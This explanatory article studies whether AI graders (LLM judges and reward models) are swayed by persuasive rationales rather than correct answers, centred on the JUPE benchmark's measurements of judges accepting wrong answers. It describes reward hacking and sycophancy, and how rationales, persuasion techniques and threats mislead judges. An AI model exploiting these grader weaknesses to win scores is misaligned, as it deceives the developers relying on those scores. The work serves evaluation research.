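# Whether automated graders reward the rationale or the correctness of the answer

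## How automated graders score an answer and its rationale

An automated grader is an AI model that scores the responses of other AI models. Developers rely on graders because language models produce far more text than people can grade. A response often contains a final answer, such as a number, a name or a choice between options, which can be right or wrong by itself. It often also contains a rationale, which is either the reasoning that leads to the answer or a justification written afterwards. Many graders score both parts together and return a single number, so a high score may mean that the answer is right, or only that the argument for it reads well.

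### Kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a question, a response and an instruction to give a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response by itself, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer.

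An answer key is the known correct answer to a question. In reference-free grading, the grader is not given the key and has to judge the answer from its own knowledge or from any evidence in the prompt. A rationale can influence the verdict most in this setting, because the grader has no authoritative answer to check against.

A reward model gives a number instead of a written verdict. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

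P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a reward model learns to score correct answers higher only to the extent that the people who supplied the preferences recognised those answers and cared about correctness.

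An outcome reward model is trained on labels that mark each final answer as right or wrong, and Lambert notes that this training does not capture errors in the reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which requires a label for every step. A generative reward model generates an explanation before its verdict, so in use it looks much like an LLM judge.

### Where the scores go

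Developers publish benchmark scores based on graders' verdicts, so a lenient grader inflates a model's score. Graders are also used to choose between responses. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N responses to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale to get the highest score.

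Developers can also use these scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model produces responses, an AI grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with an AI proxy for it. Any bias in the proxy can distort what the model learns. The model may also learn to raise its reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

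In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier determines the reward. In the form that *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes, a response gets 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. When the verifier only compares the final answer with an answer key, a convincing rationale adds nothing to the reward. This works only for questions that have a checkable answer and a key, and many requests people make of language models have neither.

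### Four combinations of answer and rationale

Suppose the task is to simplify the fraction 16/64, which equals 1/4. The answer and the rationale can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: 1/4** | "Divide top and bottom by 16. That leaves 1 over 4." | "Cross out the 6 on top and the 6 below. That leaves 1 over 4." |
| **Wrong answer: 1/6** | "Divide top and bottom by 16. That leaves 1 over 4." The response then states 1/6 as its final answer. | "Divide top and bottom by 16. Since 16 goes into 64 six times, that leaves 1 over 6." |

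Crossing out the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64, but it isn't a valid method, since it would also turn 13/34 into 1/4. In the example with a sound rationale and a wrong answer, the answer has to differ from the rationale's conclusion, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. Here they differ because the result was copied incorrectly.

A grader that responds only to whether the final answer is right and one that responds only to how convincing the rationale reads would both accept 1/4 with the correct division, so that case can't distinguish them. They would disagree on the miscopied 1/6, where the working is flawless but the answer is wrong.

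The two graders also disagree about the faulty division if the persuasion-driven grader misses the error. It easily might, because the text has the same structure and tone as the sound version except for one false claim. This is probably the case that matters most in practice, since a model that gets a question wrong will tend to produce an argument that leads to its wrong answer. If the rationale were visibly bad, both graders would reject the response, and the case could not be used to tell them apart.

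Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A grader that scores the final answer accepts this solution, but one that scores persuasiveness may reject it. A teacher who marks the method would also reject it, because the cancellation is invalid. A rejection could therefore come from a grader that responds to style or from one that has checked the reasoning properly.

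Wrong answers therefore make the cleaner test. A researcher can show a grader the same wrong answer with and without a convincing rationale and count how often the verdict changes. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 judges. Repeating the comparison with right answers shows whether the rationale simply makes the grader accept more answers, right or wrong.

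### Whether a grader should read the rationale at all

The main argument for showing a grader the rationale is that it contains evidence about the answer. A judge that sees only "1/4" can do little except attempt the problem itself. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) suggest in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that judges may err partly because they get too little information from an answer alone. A capable judge that also sees the reasoning can look for the step that went wrong, much as a human expert would.

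Some tasks require the working as well as the answer. When a question asks for a proof, it already states the conclusion, so the value of the response lies entirely in the steps. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges on students' worked solutions in mathematics, where they must award partial credit and take logical validity and missing steps into account. The solution with the crossed-out sixes should score badly there, although a grader that saw only the final answer would give it full credit.

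The rationale is hardly independent evidence that an answer is correct, because it supports the answer whether the answer is right or wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this point, in which LLM judges reviewed an assistant's recommendations, such as a French restaurant in Nashville that had to fit a budget. Some of the recommended restaurants broke a requirement. In the most elaborate version, the account accompanying the recommendation included a claim that the assistant had rechecked the evidence on exactly that requirement and confirmed that the restaurant met it. Such a claim can be written without any checking, so it does not prove that the restaurant met the requirement.

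Much of this disagreement depends on whether the grader can check the steps. Anyone can verify that 16 does not go into 64 six times, so in that example the rationale makes the error easy to find. But checking may be no easier than answering the question from scratch when a derivation is long and at the edge of the grader's ability, or when a claim is about a source the grader cannot open. The grader then has to judge by fluency, structure and apparent care, which a wrong response can also have.

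In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users. They assembled 266 misconceptions and compared replies that convincingly endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

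Those endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. The final answer and the rationale also changed together in these comparisons. The results show that people and reward models can prefer a well-argued falsehood, but the comparisons cannot show how much of that preference came from the argument.

### Error rates and leniency

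A grader that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of error. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on what proportion of the answers in the test set are correct. The correct-rejection rate, the share of wrong answers the grader rejects, is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate.

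If a rationale raises the false-acceptance rate, the grader may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may have become easier to satisfy across the board. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception and memory, separates these possibilities. The theory assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression of correctness on the grader. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the grader accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

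d′ = z(correct-rejection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = ½ [z(correct-rejection rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion p of the area lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the grader does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A c of 0 means it has no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers, and a lower c means it is more lenient toward all answers.

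Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, mixes the two quantities together. Take an invented grader that marks equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, first without rationales and then with them:

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.29 |

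Accuracy is unchanged because the grader gains as much on correct answers as it loses on wrong ones, but its false-acceptance rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. On a test set where 90% of the answers were correct, the same change would raise accuracy from 62% to 78% and look like a large improvement. Cai and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real judges, whose average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points while their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

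Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test, though both have a d′ of about 2. The lower scorer remembers just as well but says "yes, I saw that" too readily.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that d′ is independent of leniency only if the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no verdicts alone. If the assumption fails, a change in leniency alone can change d′. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% also makes z infinite, so researchers first apply a small correction to the counts.

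The sign of c depends on which verdict counts as "yes". The formulas above use acceptance, but Chen and colleagues use rejection, so in their results a more negative c means a stricter judge. They also found that rationales can make judges stricter. As the accounts of the assistant's checking grew more elaborate, the most susceptible of their five judges went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while the judges as a group still caught nearly every error. The judges always had the evidence that exposed each error, so the errors were much easier to catch than in ordinary reference-free grading.

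## Fourteen multimodal judges, with the answer fixed and the explanation varied

A multimodal model takes images as well as text, and developers use such models to grade answers to questions about pictures. The judge is given the picture, so in principle it can check an answer without relying on the rationale. Cai and colleagues built their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), around such questions. For each item they fixed the image, the question and the candidate answer, and varied only the text that came with the answer.

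The judges had no answer key. Each one chose one of four verdicts: definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted either kind of "incorrect" as a rejection and either kind of "correct" as an acceptance. They shuffled the order of the four options so that a judge's tendency to pick the first one would not create a false pattern.

### The questions and the candidate answers

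The questions come from six existing datasets and cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer each question with extended reasoning and dropped those it got wrong or flagged for a poor image, ambiguous wording or a mistaken answer key. Four people later checked a sample of 60 items, and a majority agreed with the key on 93% of the questions they considered sound. A few answers labeled wrong in JUPE may therefore be right, but the same answers appear in every condition, so labeling errors can't explain why the verdicts change.

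The main set has 180 questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, supplied the candidate answers, of which 84 are right and 96 wrong. The wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, not ones designed to fool a judge. The questions were hard for the judges too, who got 52% right on average when answering them themselves.

Another 70 questions form an easy set. At most one of the models used to gauge difficulty got any given one of them wrong. Natural mistakes are rare on such questions, so the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to invent a plausible wrong answer and an argument for it.

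### The accompanying text

On the main set, each judge saw the same candidate answers under six conditions:

- No rationale.
- A reasoning chain, which GPT-5.4 mini produced together with its answer.
- A plain justification. Here GPT-5.4 mini received the image, the question and the answer, and explained why this was the answer.
- A persuasive argument. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the reasoning chain using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure or threats.
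- Empty text, a fixed template that sounds like an explanation but has no content about the item.
- A swapped rationale, meaning the reasoning chain from a different item in the same field.

One question asks which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita at the end of the period. In the plain justification for "Ethiopia", Pakistan is lowest at the right-hand end of the chart and Ethiopia is just above it. A persuasive version gives the same reading and adds that this is the fair standard everyone would agree on. The empty text mentions spatial arrangement and salient features but names no country. One swapped rationale is about Tajikistan's share of the disease burden.

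The researchers wrote two versions of each persuasive argument, one with the image available to the writer and one without, for a total of 82 persuasive texts per question. Human raters, who did not know which condition a text came from, scored how well it read as reasoning for the answer. Reasoning chains and persuasive arguments averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and the two controls about 1.9.

### More wrong answers get through

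The 14 judges comprised six proprietary models from Google and OpenAI and eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their average rejection rates were:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Reasoning chain | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
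| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Swapped rationale | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without a rationale, and about 70% with any of the three supportive rationales.

Supportive rationales also changed verdicts that the judges had given with full confidence. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" without a rationale, the same judge accepted 36% to 39% when a supportive rationale was added, and called 23% "definitely correct". Some verdicts would have flipped anyway, because the prompt was longer and the options were in a different order. The empty text gives a rough measure of this effect. When it replaced the rationale, judges accepted only 10% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect", and called 7% "definitely correct".

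The effect varied widely between judges. The open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw a supportive rationale. InternVL3.5-8B was the worst affected in relative terms, with its rate falling from 42% to 10% when it saw a plain justification. The rate fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with a rationale than without one.

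The choice of persuasive technique made no difference on average. Three models rated each text from 1 to 5 for how rhetorical it was. Plain justifications averaged 1.5, and the persuasive arguments ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0 depending on the technique. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how much rejections fell. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points when the writer could see the image. The least rhetorical technique, which packs the text with information, lowered it by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed from judge to judge, so none reliably beat the others.

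I wouldn't read this as showing that rhetoric is harmless.

The persuasive texts all kept the evidence from the reasoning chain, and none scored in the upper part of the scale, so the comparison only covers moderate rhetoric added to an argument that already worked. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that inserting persuasive phrases into wrong mathematics solutions raised the scores LLM judges gave them.

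### Empty text and swapped rationales

The empty template moved the judges slightly toward rejection, so the mere presence of text did not make them more lenient. The criterion c, which measures a judge's threshold for accepting an answer, rose by 0.08 on average. The template ends by expressing only "moderate confidence", which may account for part of that small rise.

Swapped rationales had a much larger effect. All 14 judges became stricter, and c rose by 0.95 on average. They rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers, but also 54% of the correct ones. Swapped rationales have the style and vocabulary of the right field, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote them in the same way as the ordinary reasoning chains, so they should have made judges more likely to accept an answer if judges were responding to fluent technical prose alone.

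Together, the controls indicate that a rationale earns credit when it supports the specific answer given to the specific question. The judges are evidently much better at detecting whether a rationale fits the answer than whether the answer fits the picture.

The swapped rationale is not a neutral baseline, because the mismatch suggests that something went wrong. A person might also distrust an answer about Ethiopia that came with a paragraph about Tajikistan. But the judges were prompted only to decide whether the final answer was correct given the image, and irrelevant text doesn't change that. By that standard, the additional rejections of correct answers are errors.

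Ordinary rationales that supported their answers more strongly did not have a larger effect. The researchers used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain justifications averaged 0.70 and reasoning chains 0.49, yet the chains reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers slightly more. The controls scored close to 0. A rationale may only need to point clearly to the answer, and arguing for it more tightly may add little.

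### A lower threshold for right and wrong answers alike

Supportive rationales made the judges reject fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. To separate leniency (c) from discriminability (d′), take the average rates without a rationale, where the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones:

z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729

d′ = −0.192 − (−0.729) = 0.54

c = ½ (−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46

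With plain justifications, the rates fall to 29.7% and 12.6%:

z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146

d′ = −0.533 − (−1.146) = 0.61

c = ½ (−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84

The criterion (c) fell by 0.38, while discriminability (d′) rose by less than 0.1. Cai and colleagues also calculated both measures for each judge separately and averaged the changes, with nearly the same result: c fell by 0.39 and d′ rose by 0.04.

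The main argument for showing a judge the rationale is that the reasoning helps it find mistakes. If it had helped much here, d′ should have risen clearly. A benefit is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the average change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and a gain of 0.26 would be substantial from a starting value of 0.54. The interval for c, from −0.50 to −0.29, is entirely below zero, so the direction of the shift in leniency is clear.

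How well accuracy conceals the shift depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Applying the same average rates to different proportions of wrong answers gives:

| Share of candidate answers that are wrong | Judge's accuracy without rationales | Judge's accuracy with plain justifications |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| 53% (the JUPE main set) | 58.4% | 56.6% |
| 80% | 49.3% | 41.2% |

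On JUPE's mix of correct and wrong answers, accuracy drops by 1.8 points. If 80% of the candidates were wrong, it would drop by about 8 points, and if only 20% were wrong, it would rise by about 6. A developer who validated a judge on mostly correct answers could conclude that rationales help, then use the same judge on harder questions where they lower accuracy. Swapped rationales, by contrast, raise accuracy on JUPE's mix to about 61%, because the judges reject many more answers and slightly over half the answers are wrong.

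GPT-5.4 mini answers 47% of the main set correctly. At the average rates, the judges would accept 67% of its answers without rationales and 78% with plain justifications. Adding a justification to each answer therefore raises the apparent score by about 12 points without changing any answer.

A uniform change in leniency matters less when a developer only wants to rank responses and they all include similar rationales. But when only some responses include a rationale, two identical wrong answers can receive different verdicts.

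The judges did use the pictures. When the researchers replaced every image with a blank one for 11 of the judges, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct answers without a rationale shrank from 17 points to 6. Adding a plain justification still made these judges accept many more answers, even though they had no picture to check it against. Their rejection rate fell from 54% to 30% for correct answers and from 60% to 37% for wrong ones.

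### Questions that the judges can answer

Judges also rejected fewer wrong answers on the easy set when given persuasive arguments, so the difficulty of the main set mostly fails to explain why a judge might defer to a rationale. The judges answered 93% of the easy questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the invented wrong answers without a rationale and 77% with persuasive arguments. The rejection rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges.

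Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, but it still accepted about 14% of the wrong answers when they came without a rationale and about 20% when they came with a persuasive argument. Evidently, a judge that can answer a question doesn't always use that ability when grading someone else's answer.

The drop is about 7 points here, compared with 12.5 for persuasive arguments on the main set. Knowing the answer probably protects the judges somewhat, but GPT-5.4 mini also made natural mistakes in one set and deliberate ones in the other, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot.

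Other experiments have found a similar gap between what judges can see and how they grade. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses and changed visual details in them, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Two existing judges failed to score the original above the altered version in 30.5% and 23.5% of cases. In more than half of those failures, the judge had correctly answered a direct question about the image. Judges picked out the bad response much more reliably when the researchers also damaged its reasoning, so they could act more easily on a flaw in the text than on a conflict with the picture.

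Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had judges choose between two answers that people had already compared. The judges' accuracy in matching people's choices was 41 to 59 points lower when people had preferred the less informative answer than when they had preferred the more informative one. The paired answers differ, as does the amount of supporting detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a rationale the way JUPE does. But it suggests that the problem extends to pairwise grading, where a judge sees the better and worse answers side by side.

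### Two judges that did not become more lenient

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna are the only judges whose criterion did not move toward acceptance when they saw supportive rationales. They are very different models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes its model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the fast, low-cost member of its series.

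The content of the rationale had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts. It rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without a rationale and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a supportive one. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 under all three supportive rationales, about the same as the 0.11 rise with the empty text. Swapped rationales made it stricter, but by less than they did any other judge. Accuracy on the questions doesn't fully explain this resistance. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of them correctly, against 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

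GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when it was given plain justifications. It rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of correct ones, down from 22.6%. This raised its d′ by 0.50, the largest gain of any judge in that condition. The empty text also raised Luna's d′, by 0.29, so much of the improvement can't come from evidence in the rationale. In each condition without persuasion, each judge graded only 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, so a single judge's figures are fairly noisy.

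Luna's advantage did not carry over to another set of 120 questions, which the researchers built about objects in everyday scenes. Each question had one correct and one incorrect candidate answer. Luna rejected 75% of the wrong answers when they had no rationale and 71% when they had a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate again barely changed, from 92.5% to 90.8%.

### Other writers, pictures and response formats

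Across the 12 judges that graded the everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered the share of wrong answers rejected from 73% to 57.5%. The effect was at least as large as on the main set, even though these judges were much better at grading the everyday scenes. A different model, Grok 4.6, wrote the rationales.

The researchers then added a red box around the object named in the candidate answer. For a wrong answer, the box marked the wrong object, which gave the judges enough information to reject the answer. Yet their rejection rate for wrong answers fell further, to 50.3%, while the rate for correct answers hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.6%. The judges seem to have treated the box as support for the answer, although marking where an object is doesn't show that it answers the question.

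On the main set, it also mattered little which model wrote the justifications. Plain justifications for the same answers lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.4 points when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them and by 12.7 points when GPT-5.4 mini did. In a smaller test with eight judges, Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the answers and the reasoning, and the rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 42% to 29.5%. The effect of plain justifications did vary by subject, from about 21 points on the pictures that tend to cause hallucination to 8 to 9 points on charts and medical images.

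JUPE normally gives the judge the answer and the rationale as separate fields, which makes them relatively easy to tell apart. Real responses usually combine them, so the researchers also tested six open judges on merged responses that gave the explanation and then the final answer. To compare the formats, they converted the four verdicts into ratings from 0 ("definitely incorrect") to 100 ("definitely correct"). Supportive rationales raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points with separate fields and by 20 to 23 points in the merged format, from nearly the same starting level.

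Ratings of correct answers also rose more in the merged format, by 17 to 18.5 points instead of 13 to 15. But the larger increase was for wrong answers, so the main JUPE results may understate what happens when a judge grades an ordinary written response.

Asking these six judges to reason before giving a verdict raised their average rating of wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9 even when the answers came with no rationale, and supportive rationales added another 10 to 11.5 points. The main experiment kept the proprietary judges' built-in reasoning at the lowest available setting, and this test covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so a strong proprietary judge that reasons at length might still do better.

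### Adding a warning to the judge's prompt

The researchers tried five remedies on ten of the judges, each consisting of one extra sentence in the prompt. With persuasive arguments from a writer who could see the image, the average results were:

| Instruction to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale shown, no extra instruction | 40.2% | 22.5% |
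| Rationale shown, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling the judges to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points they had lost. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, whose rates of rejecting wrong answers each rose by about 22 points. The other eight judges gained 2 points on average, and two of them did slightly worse.

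For Gemma 3-12B, the instruction almost exactly reversed the effect of the rationale. With the instruction, it rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of correct answers, up from 9.8%. Its d′ works out at 0.64 in both cases, so the instruction made the judge stricter but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. That is a reasonable fix if leniency is the only problem, but it depends on the judge responding to the instruction by about the right amount, and most of the others barely responded.

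Summarising the explanation first had the most uneven results. Gemini 3 Flash's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 31% to 42%, slightly above its rate without a rationale. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 16% to 31%, but Gemma 3-12B's fell from 26% to 16%. Because the average hardly moved, a developer looking only at that figure would miss these changes.

Telling judges to determine their own answer first raised the rejection of wrong answers by only 3 points. However, the prompt allowed a judge to output only the letter of its verdict, so it could not write down its own answer first, unlike in the commit-first grading that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests. A judge could work out an answer only internally, and it could ignore that answer when grading. The small gain is therefore poor evidence against having a judge solve the problem before it grades.

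## Text judges that see the reasoning behind an answer

The judges in JUPE could check each answer against a picture. A judge that grades a short factual answer in text usually has only what it learned in training, so the reasoning behind the answer may be its only other evidence. To test how judges use that reasoning, Tu and colleagues had ten models grade the same answers twice, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the reasoning chain that led to it.

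Most of the results concern answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasoned at length and then answered briefly. The questions came from four existing datasets, 500 from each. Natural Questions has questions about single facts, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 has competition math problems.

The researchers call GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strong judges because of their size and how well they answer such questions themselves. The other seven, which they call weak, have between 8 and 70 billion parameters. All ten date from 2024 or 2025.

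Each judge had to reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not. A rejection can therefore mean that the judge was unsure or that it thought the answer was wrong. The format also kept the judges from writing out their own reasoning.

### A judge misled and a judge helped

One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel, but the answer in the key is Lisa Stelly. Its chain of reasoning starts by placing the song on the album *American Idiot*, when it is on *21st Century Breakdown*. Next comes the possibility that the girl was a fan at the video shoot. Kessel's name then appears as a belief and is confirmed without any new evidence. Tu and colleagues use this case to show how a weak judge goes wrong. The reasoning is consistent after the first mistake, so a judge without knowledge of the album has no obvious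 step to mark as wrong.

The other question is when Toyota first came to the United States. The answer key gives 1957, and Qwen3-8B answered 1958. Here the strong judges spotted the error once they could read the chain, which dates the first sale and the first dealership to 1958. The chain also includes 1957 as the year some sources give for the first import, before concluding that 1958 is the commonly accepted date. A judge that half remembers the right year might recognise it on seeing 1957 in the chain.

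### Results on Natural Questions

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were correct, and the other 76.8% were wrong. The paper reports each kind of error as a share of all 500 answers. Dividing the share that were wrong but accepted by 76.8% gives the false-acceptance rate, and dividing the share that were correct but rejected by 23.2% gives the false-rejection rate. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, the wrong answers it accepted rose from 38.2% to 65.8% of all answers, so its false-acceptance rate rose from 50% to 86%.

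The table below gives these rates for every judge, along with d′, which measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. All figures are calculated from the paper's published results. In each cell, the first number is without the reasoning chain and the second is with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
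| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 16% → 6% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% → 83% | 3% → 1% | 1.53 → 1.41 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
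| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. The increase was smallest for Qwen3-32B, which already accepted three quarters of wrong answers without it. The strong judges instead rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect.

On another sample from Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 54% of its own answers when it graded them without the reasoning and 62% with it. When the researchers asked it to answer and then immediately judge itself, it accepted 61%. Two larger Qwen3 judges accepted 63% and 65% of the same answers when they saw the reasoning, so the weak judges were not just favouring their own text.

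### Did the strong judges get better or just stricter?

Seeing the reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% and DeepSeek's from 63.4% to 76.2%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 74.0%. Tu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that strong judges can use reasoning to find mistakes they would otherwise miss. But d′, which measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, fell slightly for all three, so there is no sign that they got better at this overall.

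Claude's criterion, c, rose from −0.37 to 0.64, which means it accepted answers much less readily. It rejected 81 more wrong answers and 40 more correct ones. This raised its accuracy only because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one. If half the answers had been correct, the same error rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

The formulas for d′ and c imply that Claude's accuracy would have been about 87% if it had kept its original d′ of 1.88 and only raised its threshold to the new level. Greater strictness therefore more than accounts for the actual improvement to 84%.

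The extra strictness was more useful for DeepSeek, which started out very lenient, with a c of −0.62, and ended with almost no bias, with a c of about 0. Its accuracy would have risen from 73% to 76% even on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers.

These estimates are imprecise because only 116 of the answers were correct. For Claude and Qwen3-8B, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, so neither judge's fall is reliable by itself. The fall in d′ across all ten judges is stronger evidence, although they graded the same answers and so aren't ten independent tests. Some judges probably found real errors, as in the Toyota example, but they seem to have lost at least as much by doubting correct answers.

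On HotpotQA, extra strictness lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 78.6% to 76.8%. Its false-acceptance rate fell from 16% to 7%, but its false-rejection rate rose from 38% to 68%.

Chen and colleagues found a similar shift in judges that reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which were correct. When the customer reviews did not identify the restaurant, more elaborate accounts of the assistant's checking lowered the judges' average accuracy from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall. The two Claude judges changed little while three open models became much stricter, so becoming stricter isn't limited to strong judges.

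The reasons those judges gave may help explain the rejections on Natural Questions. Even when every review named its restaurant, about half of the wrongful rejections came from judges that treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. A long reasoning chain contains many claims that a judge can't confirm, and Claude may have reacted to them in the same way.

### Results on mathematics

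On GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have had the same accuracy. When Qwen3-8B graded these answers itself, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

The researchers also made a balanced set from MATH-500, with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers. On this set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when it saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, and it both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones.

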